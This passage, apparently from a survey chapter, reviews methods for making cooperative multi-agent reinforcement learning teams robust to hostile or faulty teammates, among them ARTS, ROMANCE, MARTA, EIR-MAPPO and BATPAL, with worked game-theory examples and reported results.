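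$$W(\pi) = \min_{\varphi:\, |\varphi| \le k} \; \min_{\pi_\alpha} V_{\pi, \pi_\alpha}(s, \varphi)$$

by changing its own policy alone, where $|\varphi|$ is the number of attackers. Here the minimum over sets comes after the choice of policy, so the defenders get no advance notice of who is corrupt.

Nika and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists in general-sum Markov games, where each agent may have its own reward. They also give a method that uses a model of the environment and provably converges to an equilibrium under standard assumptions. An equilibrium can still have a poor return. For example, two agents that both refuse to lift a load may be in equilibrium, since neither can gain by lifting alone. For larger problems, Nika and colleagues propose a practical algorithm, Adversarially Robust Training, in which the agents learn independently by gradient steps, with the defenders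 updating to raise the return and the attacker to lower it. The algorithm made agents more resilient in cooperative and mixed environments.

### Drawing attackers at random

An algorithm can sample sets of attackers at random instead of solving for every set. Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020) proposed such a method, ARTS, in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. Each of the $N$ agents has two policies, one that pursues the team's goal and a hostile counterpart. The designer sets the share of attackers in advance. In every episode, the algorithm picks that share of the agents at random, replaces them with their hostile counterparts, and updates both sides from the result. Only the attackers can tell who is on which side.

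Preparing each of eight agents for every combination of four attackers would take 35 separate teams of attackers per agent. ARTS needs only 16 policies in total because it reuses the hostile policies, each of which learns to work with whichever allies are drawn.

The test was a simulated factory, a five-by-five grid of machines joined by conveyor belts. Each agent had to complete four tasks at particular machines before reaching the exit, and agents could pass one another only at certain points. When three quarters of the team was hostile, teams trained without attackers never completed more than half of their non-hostile agents' work. Teams trained with that share of attackers did much better. In the eight-agent version, one variant completed more than 60% of this work whenever at least half of the team was hostile.

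The trained defenders were resilient but cautious, and tended to avoid all other agents because they could not tell which ones were attackers. In the eight-agent factory, defenders trained with three quarters of the team hostile had a lower completion rate when partnered with agents trained only to cooperate. Phan and colleagues suggest developing agents that adapt safely during play, which is the aim of methods that infer which agents can be trusted.

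The share of attackers is also hard to choose. In a follow-up, *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021) found that training without attackers beat training with half the team hostile in a factory with four agents, but the opposite was true with sixteen. Their new method, RADAR, draws a different share for each phase of training. Each side's value function is the sum of its members' values, so a side can grow or shrink between episodes. RADAR again uses $2N$ policies, and its expected computation grows in proportion to team size.

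Each team's score was its worst result across tests with unfamiliar partners or with a quarter, half or three quarters of the team hostile. RADAR had the best score in both factories and in the larger of two predator-prey games, while ordinary methods matched it in the smaller game. It gave up a little performance with cooperative partners in most settings. M3DDPG came last throughout. Ordinary methods did especially badly in the factory with sixteen agents, even though a larger team has more members to make up for a failure.

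Both factory studies also tried training with all but one agent hostile, with poor results. The lone defender improved quickly at first, but its performance fell once the attackers learned to block its path. A defender that fails whatever it does gets no useful feedback from its reward.

### Evolving a varied population

The attackers in ARTS and RADAR control agents for whole episodes, and those agents are chosen at random. In ROMANCE, the method of Yuan and colleagues, an attacker learns which agent to attack and when, but it can force only a fixed number $K$ of actions per episode so that the game stays winnable.

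The attacker always forces the action that the victim's own value function rates lowest, so at each step it only has to pick one of the $N$ agents to strike or wait. If the defenders' policies stay fixed, this is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The state is the world state plus the number of strikes left, and the reward is the negative of the team's reward. An attacker that learns this way tends to use all its strikes at the start, so the researchers add a penalty for striking too readily.

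One attacker, however strong, would teach the team to resist only one pattern of attack. ROMANCE therefore keeps an archive of attackers and updates it in generations:

1. Select several attackers from the archive, favouring those that do the most harm.
2. Train them further against the current team, with a bonus for choosing different victims from one another in the same situations.
3. Compare each new attacker with the most similar one in the archive. Add it if the two differ enough, and otherwise keep one of the two at random.
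4. When the archive is full, delete the oldest attacker.

These updates alternate with training the team against the selected attackers. While an attacker's policy stays fixed, it acts as part of the environment, just as frozen defenders do for an attacker. Yuan and colleagues prove that the defenders' problem is then another Dec-POMDP, so QMIX or a similar algorithm can handle it unchanged. The proof assumes a fixed attacker and doesn't show that the two sides converge when both keep learning.

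The researchers compared five ways of training on six StarCraft maps, with budgets of four to eight strikes. These are the win rates in per cent, averaged over the maps:

| Training | No attack | Random strikes | Strong unseen attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 95 | 75 | 32 |
| With random strikes | 96 | 76 | 53 |
| With one learning attacker | 87 | 69 | 58 |
| With a population, variety not enforced | 94 | 80 | 70 |
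| ROMANCE | 96 | 83 | 83 |

Training with random attacks preserves normal play but gives limited protection against attackers that choose when to strike. Training against a single learning attacker protects slightly better, but lowers performance by eight points when there is no attack. ROMANCE avoids both problems. Its results worsened on one map when the researchers removed or nearly removed the bonus for variety, which supports their explanation of why the method works.

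The last column favours ROMANCE, however, because the unseen attackers came from extra runs of its own generator, and the other methods had not trained against attackers of that kind. A harder test allowed more strikes than in training. On a map where training allowed eight, ROMANCE's win rate fell from 82% at eight strikes to 67% at ten and 42% at fourteen. At fourteen, the next best method won 19% of the time and QMIX 3%.

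### Striking the agents that come to help

If an attacker strikes one agent at a time, the others can learn to compensate by healing or guarding the victim. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack that exploits this response by targeting one agent first and then those most likely to help it. The matching defence, WALL, trains the team with an ordinary algorithm while the attack is active.

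The attacker first picks a random agent and forces it to take the action with the lowest team value. To find which agents would likely help, the attacker calculates how a training update would change every other agent's values to make up for the loss. It converts each agent's old and new values into action probabilities and selects the $m$ agents whose probabilities change most. For the next few steps, it forces those agents to act as harmfully as possible.

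The attacker must also choose when to begin. A neural network trained on recorded episodes predicts the outcome of starting an attack at each of the next 20 steps. The attacker is more likely to start immediately if the predicted loss in team value from doing so is large compared with the losses from starting later. One parameter controls how strongly the timing depends on these predictions, so it can range from almost random to concentrated at critical moments.

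Teams trained with earlier robust methods were highly vulnerable to the Wolfpack attack, while WALL improved robustness against a wide range of attacks. A method may look weak against Wolfpack partly because the attacker can force more actions for the same nominal budget. ROMANCE's budget counts every forced action, but Wolfpack's counts time steps, and several agents can be forced in the same step. An opening strike followed by three steps against two helpers uses four steps but forces seven actions, so two such attacks fit into a budget of eight steps and force 14 actions.

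The attack identifies helpers from value estimates, not from what the agents do next, and an agent whose estimated values change a lot might still take the same action. If the estimates are poor, the attack may miss the real helpers, and the defenders then train against something closer to attacks on randomly chosen groups.

### Putting a price on each fault

Most faults in real machines, such as a jammed motor or a brief controller failure, are not strategic. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed MARTA for such cases in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*. MARTA adds two learners to the team during training. At every step, a Switcher decides whether a fault occurs and in which agent, and an Adversary supplies the faulty action, which may be random or as harmful as possible.

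Each fault costs the Switcher an amount $c$. It therefore learns to minimise the team's reward plus these costs:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t, a_t) + c \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{fault at } t]\big)\Big].$$

A fault is worthwhile for the Switcher only if it reduces the team's expected return by more than $c$. In the lifting game, a partner that holds back reduces the team's expected return by $10q$, where $q$ is the probability that the defender lifts. With $c = 7$, the Switcher therefore causes faults only if the defender lifts more than 70% of the time. With $c = 0$ it can cause faults freely, as in pure max-min training, and with $c$ above 10 it never causes any. The designer can thus choose a point between these two extremes. But the right value of $c$ depends on the scale of the rewards and has no direct link to how often faults occur. Mguni and colleagues therefore also offer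 a version with a fixed budget of faults, in which the Switcher tracks how many remain.

They prove that the game has exactly one minimax value. The proof relies on a contraction, an operation that brings any two value functions closer together each time. A simplified version shows why it works. Suppose that the defenders know at once which agent has failed, and let $v$ count both the rewards and the Switcher's costs. One application of the operation gives

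$$Tv(s) = \min\Big\{ \max_a \big[R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,v(s')\big],\;\; c + \min_i \max_{a_{-i}} \min_{f_i} \big[R(s, f_i, a_{-i}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,v(s')\big] \Big\}.$$

The first term is the value if the Switcher waits, and the second is the value if it incurs a penalty of $c$ to make agent $i$ take the faulty action $f_i$.

If two value functions $v$ and $w$ differ by at most $d$ in any state, the terms in square brackets differ by at most $\gamma d$, because the rewards and the cost are the same for both. Taking a maximum or a minimum cannot widen that gap, and adding $c$ to both does not change it, so $Tv$ and $Tw$ also differ by at most $\gamma d$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the gap shrinks to less than 1% of its original size after 44 applications of $T$. Repeatedly applying $T$ therefore leads to the same value function from every starting guess.

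Mguni and colleagues prove convergence for learning with tables and with linear functions, but note that the guarantees do not extend directly to deep networks. Their learning rule also uses the full state, which agents in a Dec-POMDP do not observe. The theorem makes the training problem well defined, but it does not guarantee a robust team, because the unique value may still be low.

Adding MARTA to QMIX raised the final return with faults present by 11% in a traffic game, 21% in a pursuit game and 45% in a foraging game where agents must combine their strength to collect food. In SMACv2, a newer version of the StarCraft benchmark, the gain was 115% with three Marines but 9% with eight. A single fault affects a larger share of a small team, which may explain the difference. The percentages don't show the absolute returns, and a low baseline can make a small improvement look large. Each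 result is an average of only three training runs.

A more informative comparison replaced the learned Switcher with one that caused faults at random. In the pursuit game, the learned version did much better, so when the faults occurred and which agent they affected mattered, not just their presence. In the traffic game, the Switcher concentrated its faults at junctions and at the points where cars enter or leave, the places where one car's mistake can cause a collision.

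MARTA also outperformed M3DDPG in the pursuit game. It did about as well as EIR, a method in which agents form beliefs about their teammates, when the same agent was faulty in training and testing, and better than EIR when any agent could fail at any step. The test faults came and went with a fixed probability at each step, so a belief-based method had little time to identify the faulty agent. For the same reason, the tests show little about an attacker that keeps control of one agent.

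### Cutting the links between agents

The strategic attackers described so far all look for actions that lower the estimated value. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), from the research group behind Wolfpack, argue that this search can miss failures of coordination, such as agents being unable to see one another or no longer responding to what the others do. Their method, IBAL, repeatedly divides the team into two groups and trains it while an attacker weakens the connection between the groups.

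The attacker measures the connection by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If two agents always turn the same way, left or right with equal probability, seeing one turn reveals the other, and the mutual information is one bit. If they turn independently, it is zero. For groups $G_1$ and $G_2$ with history $h_t$, IBAL splits the influence of the second group on the first into two parts:

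$$I\big(o_{t+1}^{G_1}, a_t^{G_1};\, a_t^{G_2} \mid h_t\big) = I\big(o_{t+1}^{G_1};\, a_t^{G_2} \mid a_t^{G_1}, h_t\big) + I\big(a_t^{G_1};\, a_t^{G_2} \mid h_t\big).$$

The first part measures how much the actions of $G_2$ affect what $G_1$ sees next. The attacker reduces it by setting selected entries of $G_1$'s observations to zero. The second part measures how closely the two groups' actions are related, and the attacker reduces it by changing actions.

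Testing every combination of hidden entries would take too long, so Lee and colleagues score each entry by how much information it carries about each agent in the other group, and hide the entries with the highest total. They prove that the remaining influence is at most the sum of these scores plus a term that was negligible in their experiments. The attacker needs to compute the scores only once and can add them up again for every new division of the team. In a StarCraft team of eight, with one agent cut off from the other seven, the highest-scoring entries matched those that show the other agents, so hiding them in effect blinded the agent to its teammates.

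As with ROMANCE, a fixed attacker becomes part of the environment, so the defenders can train with a standard algorithm. IBAL outperformed earlier robust methods under a range of attacks and when some agents were missing. The result with missing agents fits the method especially well, because the other agents can neither see nor influence a missing teammate.

Weakening the connection between groups of agents does not always do the most harm. If a task needs little coordination, separating the groups may barely reduce performance. An attacker can also do damage by keeping its influence and using it to mislead the others, which is the reverse of what IBAL trains for. Value-based attackers remain better suited to that threat.

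### How strong are the training attackers?

Training against attackers gives a good estimate of the worst case only if those attackers are close to the most harmful possible. Li, Xu and colleagues argue that the attackers used in existing defences often are not. In their experiments, such defences did well against the attackers they had trained with but failed against those they faced at test time. The researchers suspect that RoM-Q's training never found the most harmful attackers, so its policy worked only against weak ones.

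Dividing training among scenarios could cause this. If a team of ten trains for a million episodes with one member as the attacker, each of the ten possible scenarios gets 100,000 episodes. If the million episodes are spread over all 1,023 scenarios, each gets fewer than 1,000. An undertrained attacker overestimates the minimum, as M3DDPG's single gradient step can, so the team may end up with a dangerous policy.

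The gap between training and testing shows that the training attackers were not the worst possible, since a new attacker could lower the finished team's return further. But the number of scenarios may not be the reason. Defenders keep changing while the attackers learn, so even an attacker with a single scenario may never fully adapt to them. Comparing the same method trained on one scenario and on many would distinguish between the two explanations.

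Supporters of selective attacks can reply that training effort need not be divided equally. ARTS shares each hostile policy among many scenarios, though one policy then has to suit them all. ROMANCE and MARTA learn which agents deserve the most attention, and the comparison with random faults suggests that this makes training more useful. Attack budgets also leave the defenders a chance to succeed, which gives them something to learn from. Without such a limit, training can fail, as it did in attempts to train a single defender against an otherwise hostile team.

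These savings come partly from training against a weaker threat. ROMANCE and Wolfpack force agents to take the actions that a value function rates lowest. In Lin and colleagues' StarCraft experiments, this kind of attack did less harm than a policy trained to attack. A budget of eight strikes also allows far fewer attacks than controlling an agent throughout a long battle. Yuan and colleagues tested ROMANCE against strong attackers, but these had trained against other teams. ROMANCE's win rate of 83% therefore does not show how it would fare against an attacker trained to exploit its finished policies.

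## Learning which teammates can be trusted

The defenders in Phan and colleagues' factory avoided every other agent, but a defender that could tell which agents were hostile would only need to avoid those. In the earlier example, where a defender has to follow one of two teammates, knowing which one is the attacker raises the guaranteed return from 4 to 8.

An attacker usually has to behave unusually to cause harm, and its teammates can often see that behavior. For example, a StarCraft unit that walks away from its team at the start of a battle is visibly departing from its trained policy long before the battle ends.

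### Bayesian games

In a Bayesian game, players lack some relevant fact about one another. The standard treatment goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1967 gave each player a hidden type. Before play begins, "nature", a fictitious player without goals, draws the types at random. The players know the probabilities of this draw, called the prior, but each sees only its own type. This turns ignorance about the other players into uncertainty about a chance event, which a player can reduce by watching what the others do.

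Bayes' rule gives the size of the reduction. If $b$ is the probability that a partner is faulty, then after observing some behaviour $x$ the new probability, or posterior, is

$$b' = \frac{b\,P(x \mid \text{faulty})}{b\,P(x \mid \text{faulty}) + (1-b)\,P(x \mid \text{loyal})}.$$

In the lifting game, suppose that the partner is faulty with probability 0.2, and that a faulty partner always holds back while a loyal one always lifts. Before the lift, the partner should give a signal. A faulty partner misses it with probability 0.9 and a loyal one with probability 0.1. If the signal does not come, the posterior is

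$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69.$$

This is above 0.6, the point at which working alone becomes better, so the missed signal changes the defender's choice. If the signal does come, $b$ falls to about 0.03 and the defender lifts. The average returns are:

| Defender's rule | Loyal partner | Faulty partner | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
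| Always lift | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Always work alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Decide by the signal | 9.4 | 3.6 | 8.24 |
| Know the partner's type | 10 | 4 | 8.8 |

An agent that uses the signal to decide whether to cooperate gets most of the protection of working alone and loses little of the benefit of teamwork. It still isn't guaranteed a return of 4, because a faulty partner sometimes gives the signal.

### EIR-MAPPO and the learned belief

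Li, Guo and colleagues built this kind of reasoning into EIR-MAPPO, a MARL algorithm based on MAPPO. At the start of each episode, nature draws the threat scenario $\varphi$, whose entries are the agents' types. The scenario stays fixed throughout the episode and contains at most one attacker. Half of the training episodes have no attacker, and in the rest each of the $N$ agents is equally likely to be the attacker.

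Assuming at most one attacker leaves a team of ten with 11 possible scenarios instead of 1,024. It also lets a defender that becomes sure of one attacker trust everyone else. If there were two attackers, the defender would wrongly trust the second. Li, Guo and colleagues regard several attackers, and attackers that act only some of the time, as straightforward extensions, but they did not test either case.

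Bayes' rule requires the probability of each action under each type, and therefore the other agents' policies, which a deployed agent does not have. EIR-MAPPO replaces the exact calculation with a neural network that reads an agent's own history and estimates who is an attacker. The simulator knows the true types, so the network can learn from labelled examples. For a single teammate with type $\varphi_j$ and estimated probability $b_j$, it minimises

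$$-\varphi_j \log b_j - (1-\varphi_j)\log(1-b_j).$$

This loss is smallest on average when $b_j$ equals the true posterior. The agent's policy takes the estimates as an extra input, so the agent can use the same policy to cooperate closely with a teammate it trusts and protect itself from one it suspects. Attackers learn alongside the defenders and try to lower the return.

The network also learns the prior used in training. In the lifting game, a defender that met faulty partners half the time in training would put the probability that its partner is faulty at 0.9 after a missed signal. If only one partner in a hundred is really faulty, the correct probability is about 0.08, and the defender should still lift. Training with too many attackers can therefore make the agents too suspicious, even if the belief network learns perfectly.

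### Deciding before or after the evidence

Game theorists distinguish between choices that are best *ex ante*, on average before anyone has observed anything, and choices that are best *ex interim*, given what a player currently believes. For a defender with history $h_i$, Li, Guo and colleagues write the two objectives as

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\varphi \sim p(\varphi)}\big[\min_{\pi_\alpha} V_{\pi,\pi_\alpha}(s,\varphi)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\varphi \sim p(\varphi \mid h_i)}\big[\min_{\pi_\alpha} V_{\pi,\pi_\alpha}(s,\varphi)\big].$$

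The ex ante objective on the left weights the scenarios by the prior, and the ex interim objective on the right weights them by the current belief. In either kind of equilibrium, the defenders maximise their objective while the attackers minimise it.

They argue that earlier methods such as M3DDPG, RoM-Q and ARTS in effect pursue the ex ante objective. They object that averaging hides the differences between scenarios that call for opposite behaviour. In the lifting game, a defender that kept using the prior of 0.2 would lift even after a missed signal, and would then earn about 3.1 on average, whereas working alone would earn 4.

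They also prove that, as an episode continues without end, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante one in every scenario. The proof assumes finitely many types, each with a prior probability above zero. Beliefs then converge to the true types, and a policy that is optimal for the true scenario cannot do worse in it than one that is optimal for an average over scenarios. The theorem does not cover the early part of an episode, when beliefs are still uncertain and a StarCraft battle may already be decided.

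The contrast can also be smaller in practice than in theory, because an agent could choose a complete plan before the episode that includes the instruction "work alone if the signal is missing". The best such plan makes the same choices as a defender that updates its beliefs. The theorem therefore shows an advantage only over agents that ignore evidence about types. A policy with memory could in principle learn the same behaviour without a separate belief.

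### Convergence and results

Li, Guo and colleagues prove that both kinds of equilibrium exist, and that training converges to an ex interim equilibrium with probability one under certain conditions. The attackers must learn much faster than the defenders, so that they can adapt while the defenders' policies barely change. The proof also assumes, among other things, that training visits every combination of state, action and type infinitely often, and that there is a stable equilibrium that attracts learning from any starting point.

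That last condition excludes much of the difficulty, and the researchers say that convergence without such restrictive assumptions remains an open problem. Raising the attackers' learning rate made training unstable in some tasks, so the researchers kept the two rates equal and updated the attackers more often.

The simplest of their three tests was a game of 100 rounds in which two agents score by choosing the same action in one state and different actions in the other. A defender that recognises an attacker should choose at random, which earns 50 on average. The other tests were a foraging game with four agents and a StarCraft battle of four Marines against three. The extra Marine is useful because if one turns against the team, three loyal Marines still face three enemies, so a defeat reflects sabotage more than the loss of a fighter.

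The researchers replaced each agent in turn with a test-time attacker. EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward achievable under attack in all three tests, and it cooperated about as well as ordinary MAPPO when there was no attack. Under attack, it also matched a version that was given the true types. Across a wider set of threats, including random teammates and noisy observations, it beat the other methods by an average of 5.81% in the simple game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft.

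The StarCraft recordings show how beliefs can help. In a team trained with attackers but without beliefs, the attacker moved forward, and two half-healthy Marines retreated as if an ally were coming to relieve them. This exposed a weaker Marine, which the enemy killed immediately. The EIR-MAPPO team was not misled. Its healthy Marines shielded the weak ones, and the team focused fire on one enemy at a time.

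### Attackers with other aims

A teammate can do harm without trying to minimise the team's return. If someone takes over an agent to make it hoard food, for example, it hurts the team only as a side effect. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, therefore let an attacker have any reward function. They judge defenders by regret, the return a defender loses by not choosing the best response to the attacker it faces.

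There are infinitely many possible reward functions, and defenders cannot observe them. The researchers' method, BATPAL, instead groups attackers by how much they would harm a reference team trained for ordinary cooperation. Let $V_{\max}$ be that team's normal return, $V_{\min}$ its return when a given agent does its worst, and $V_0(\rho)$ its return when that agent follows policy $\rho$. The severity of $\rho$ is

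$$\eta(\rho) = \frac{V_{\max} - V_0(\rho)}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}},$$

which runs from 0 for harmless to 1 for the worst case. BATPAL divides this range into $K$ equal bands and trains the defenders against the most harmful attacker in each. The belief network estimates both who the attacker is and which band it belongs to.

In the lifting game, the reference team always lifts, so a partner that holds back with probability $\eta$ has severity $\eta$. If severity is divided into four bands, the worst partner in each band holds back 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Lifting with these partners earns 7.5, 5, 2.5 and 0, while working alone earns 4, so the defender should lift in the two milder bands and work alone in the other two. A max-min defender would work alone in every band and earn 3.5 less than it could with the mildest of these partners.

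Kazari and Dán prove that a defender trained for band $k$ has regret of at most $k(V_{\max}-V_{\min})/K$ against any attacker in that band. In the example, this bound is 2.5 for the mildest band, compared with 10 if all attackers form a single band. For the most severe band, the bound is no better than with a single band. The result assumes that agents see the full state and that the defender uses the policy for the correct band, so it does not cover mistaken beliefs about the attacker's band.

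Training is more complicated than for EIR-MAPPO because each attacker tries to harm the current defenders as much as possible but must keep the harm it would do to the reference team within its band. The algorithm therefore simulates every attacker with both teams. The researchers prove that an idealised version of the attacker's learning reaches a point where small changes no longer help it much, though this may be only a local optimum. Their practical version uses a simpler update rule that the proof doesn't cover.

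The experiments used StarCraft, a foraging game and a navigation game, with ten attackers shared by all the teams. ACT was trained only to reduce the team's reward, while DYN-1 and DYN-2 also tried to look normal, DYN-2 more so. None of the defences had trained against these three. On a StarCraft map with five agents, the win rates in per cent were:

| Attacker | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | MAPPO | Defenders told the type |
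|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| ACT | 72 | 35 | 0 | 75 |
| DYN-1 | 52 | 27 | 10 | 83 |
| DYN-2 | 71 | 56 | 38 | 90 |

The last column comes from defenders trained specifically against each attacker. BATPAL also did better than EIR-MAPPO against these three attackers in the other main tests. However, on a map with eleven Marines, BATPAL won 29% of games against an attacker trained with EIR-MAPPO, while EIR-MAPPO won 51%. In ordinary foraging, the EIR-MAPPO team earned about 0.60 and the MAPPO team about 0.73, so the good teamwork that Li, Guo and colleagues reported did not carry over to this version of the game.

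The number of bands can matter a great deal. On the map with five agents, BATPAL won 16% of games against ACT with three bands, 72% with four and 79% with five. The four-band version won only 33% without the belief network and, more surprisingly, only 34% when the policy received the true band and attacker instead of an estimate. Kazari and Dán explain that severity does not fully describe how an attacker behaves. Another possible reason is that the belief network is the only part of the agent with a memory, so both changes also removed the agent's record of the episode.

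BATPAL can also prepare for several attackers by treating them as one combined agent. A StarCraft team of ten trained with three attackers won 32% of games against ACT when two agents were compromised and none when three were. The other defences tested against three attackers also won no games. Training also has to cover all 120 possible groups of three attackers.

### An attacker that waits

The update in the lifting game works because faulty partners miss more signals than loyal ones. An attacker can avoid detection by signalling as often as a loyal partner and holding back only at the lift. If the defender still expects faulty partners to miss signals, each signal it receives divides the odds of a fault by nine. After three signals, its estimated probability of a fault has fallen from 20% to about 0.03%. It then lifts and earns 0, while a defender that always works alone would have earned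 4.

A defender that expects this imitation will not become overconfident. Both types are equally likely to send any given signal, so observing the signals gives no information about the partner's type, and the defender's estimate stays at 20%. It still lifts, because lifting earns 8 on average under the prior, and it still earns 0 when the partner is an attacker.

An attacker that imitates a loyal agent must do that agent's work until it begins its sabotage. If a task consists of ten equally valuable lifts and the attacker sabotages only the last, the team still earns 90% of the possible return. The danger is greatest when most of the return depends on a single moment.

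An attacker that imitates a loyal agent before turning on its team satisfies the assumptions of EIR-MAPPO, because its type is fixed and only its behaviour changes. However, the comparison with ex ante policies assumes that beliefs converge to the truth, which may not happen during the imitation. The best evidence Li, Guo and colleagues offer against this concern is that their defence held in experiments against attackers trained against the finished defenders, including their belief networks. Those attackers could have learned to hide, but a learning attacker may never discover a strategy that works only after a long period of good behaviour.

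Kazari and Dán reply that more harmful attacks generally look more abnormal, so an attacker must do less damage to stay hidden. Their results suggest that some concealment can still help the attacker. DYN-1 did less damage than ACT against defenders that were told the type, but more against BATPAL, where the win rate was 52% under DYN-1 and 72% under ACT. The same reversal occurred on the StarCraft map with ten agents, though the differences were smaller. DYN-2, which put more weight on looking normal, did less damage than DYN-1 on both maps. Neither DYN attack was designed specifically to wait for a decisive moment, and the researchers did not train a separate attacker to exploit each team after its training was complete.

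### Security without identification

A defence can also skip identifying the compromised agents. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team that learns while under attack. A fixed but unknown group of agents sees the team's planned actions and may secretly replace its own actions. The learner sees the plan, the state and the reward, but never the replacements. It has no prior over which agents are compromised and no simulator for testing attacks.

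Let $\pi_k$ be the team's policy in episode $k$, $m_k$ its expected return under the attack that actually occurs, and $W(\pi_k)$ its return under the worst possible attack. If $v^*$ is the best worst-case return that any policy can achieve, then over $K$ episodes

$$\sum_{k=1}^K \big(v^* - W(\pi_k)\big) = \sum_{k=1}^K \big(v^* - m_k\big) + \sum_{k=1}^K \big(m_k - W(\pi_k)\big).$$

The left-hand side, called the security regret, measures how vulnerable the policies were. The first sum on the right depends on the returns the team earned. The second sum measures how much more damage the attackers could have done, which cannot be determined from the record of play.

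Suppose a defender chooses between two routes in every episode, and a compromised partner can block one of them but never does. An open route earns 1 and a blocked one earns 0. The defender always earns 1, so it can't learn from experience which route the partner can block. Over 100 episodes, it takes at least one of the routes 50 times or more. If that is the route the partner can block, the defender was exposed at least 50 times.

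Sun and Wang prove that this holds in general. For any learning algorithm, there is a case where the expected security regret is at least $K/2$ even though the actual returns could not have been better, and this is true even if the learner knows which agent is compromised. Identifying an attacker is therefore not enough when the defender doesn't know what the attacker can do. The theorem does not rule out methods such as EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL, which explore possible attacks in a simulator before deployment, but those methods depend on the simulator and the training attackers being good enough.

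They also give an algorithm whose expected security regret is at most the hidden second sum plus a term that grows roughly with $\sqrt{K}$. If the attackers always do their worst, the hidden sum is zero and the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. An attacker that holds back improves the team's returns for now but keeps the team from learning where it is vulnerable.

The guarantee is still far from practical use. It assumes a planning step that nobody has shown how to compute efficiently, and Sun and Wang ran no experiments to support their main results. The constants in the bound are also large. Even for a one-step game with one state and two agents with two actions each, the bound falls below the total reward at stake only after about five million episodes.

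## Reducing dependence on teammates without training attackers

Methods that infer trust, like those that train against attackers, are limited by the attacks simulated in training. MIR3, short for mutual information regularisation as robust regularisation, uses no attacks in training. Li, Xu and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2023 and published the journal version in October 2025. Their agents train with loyal teammates and receive a small penalty that grows with how much their actions depend on what they have observed. An agent that reacts less to its observations should also react less to a bad teammate, whichever one it is and whatever it does.

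Li, Xu and colleagues compare this to careful driving. Drivers keep a safe distance, which helps in most cases, rather than rehearsing every way another car could cause an accident.

### What earlier penalties protect against

Researchers had already shown that a simple bonus or penalty can do the work of an explicit adversary, though mostly for a single agent. The best-known case is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for acting unpredictably:

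$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\, H(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the agent's action is, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Entropy is 0 for an action that is certain and $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) for a fair coin toss.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in its way. The agent trained without the entropy bonus always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes, some of which avoided it. The paper also proves that the objective above equals the worst-case return against an adversary that can change the rewards within certain limits. A second theorem covers changes in the environment's dynamics, but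 the agent must then train on a more pessimistic reward, which is hard to calculate without a model of the environment. The protection also requires a fairly large entropy bonus.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extended the result about rewards to penalties for departing from a reference policy $\pi_0$. The usual measure of that departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$ over the agent's own actions. For a single decision and a penalty weight $\lambda$,

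$$\sum_a \pi(a) R(a) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \min_{\Delta} \sum_a \pi(a)\big(R(a) - \Delta(a)\big),$$

where the adversary may choose any changes $\Delta$ for which $\sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{\Delta(a)/\lambda} \le 1$. Its best choice is $\Delta(a) = \lambda \ln(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$. Suppose that there are two actions, that $\pi_0$ gives them equal probability, and that the agent picks the first 90% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the adversary lowers the reward of the first action by 0.59 and raises that of the second by 1.61. The agent loses 0.368 on average, which is exactly its KL penalty.

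*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) derives the penalty from the set of possible rewards. If the rewards in a state can shift by a vector of length up to $\rho$, the penalty is $\rho$ times the length of the vector of action probabilities. With four actions, that length is 1 for an agent that always takes the same action and 0.5 for one that chooses evenly among them, so choosing evenly halves the worst-case loss of reward.

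*Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) studies games in which each player prepares for the worst rewards and dynamics within a given set. It proves that such a game has the same equilibria as an ordinary game with suitable penalties, and that entropy and KL penalties correspond to particular sets of possible rewards. Finding an equilibrium can still be hard, because even with one state and two players whose expected rewards are exactly opposed, it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary two-player game without opposed rewards. The problem can be solved efficiently if the penalty splits into a separate part for each player.

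These results concern uncertain rewards and dynamics, so they do not directly cover a replaced teammate. A defender could treat its teammate as part of the environment, but replacing the teammate would then be a very large change in dynamics. In the lifting game, replacing a loyal partner with an attacker reduces the probability of a successful lift from one to zero. Eysenbach and Levine measure a change in dynamics by the ratio of old to new probabilities, which is infinite here, so their guarantee doesn't apply. McMahan and colleagues allow larger changes, but calculating the matching penalty then requires solving for the worst case, which the penalty was meant to avoid.

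### Penalising information instead of certainty

An entropy bonus makes an agent less predictable, but a team needs its members to be less easily led, which is a different property. MIR3 therefore penalises the mutual information between an agent's history $h$ and its action $a$:

$$I(h; a) = H(a) - H(a \mid h).$$

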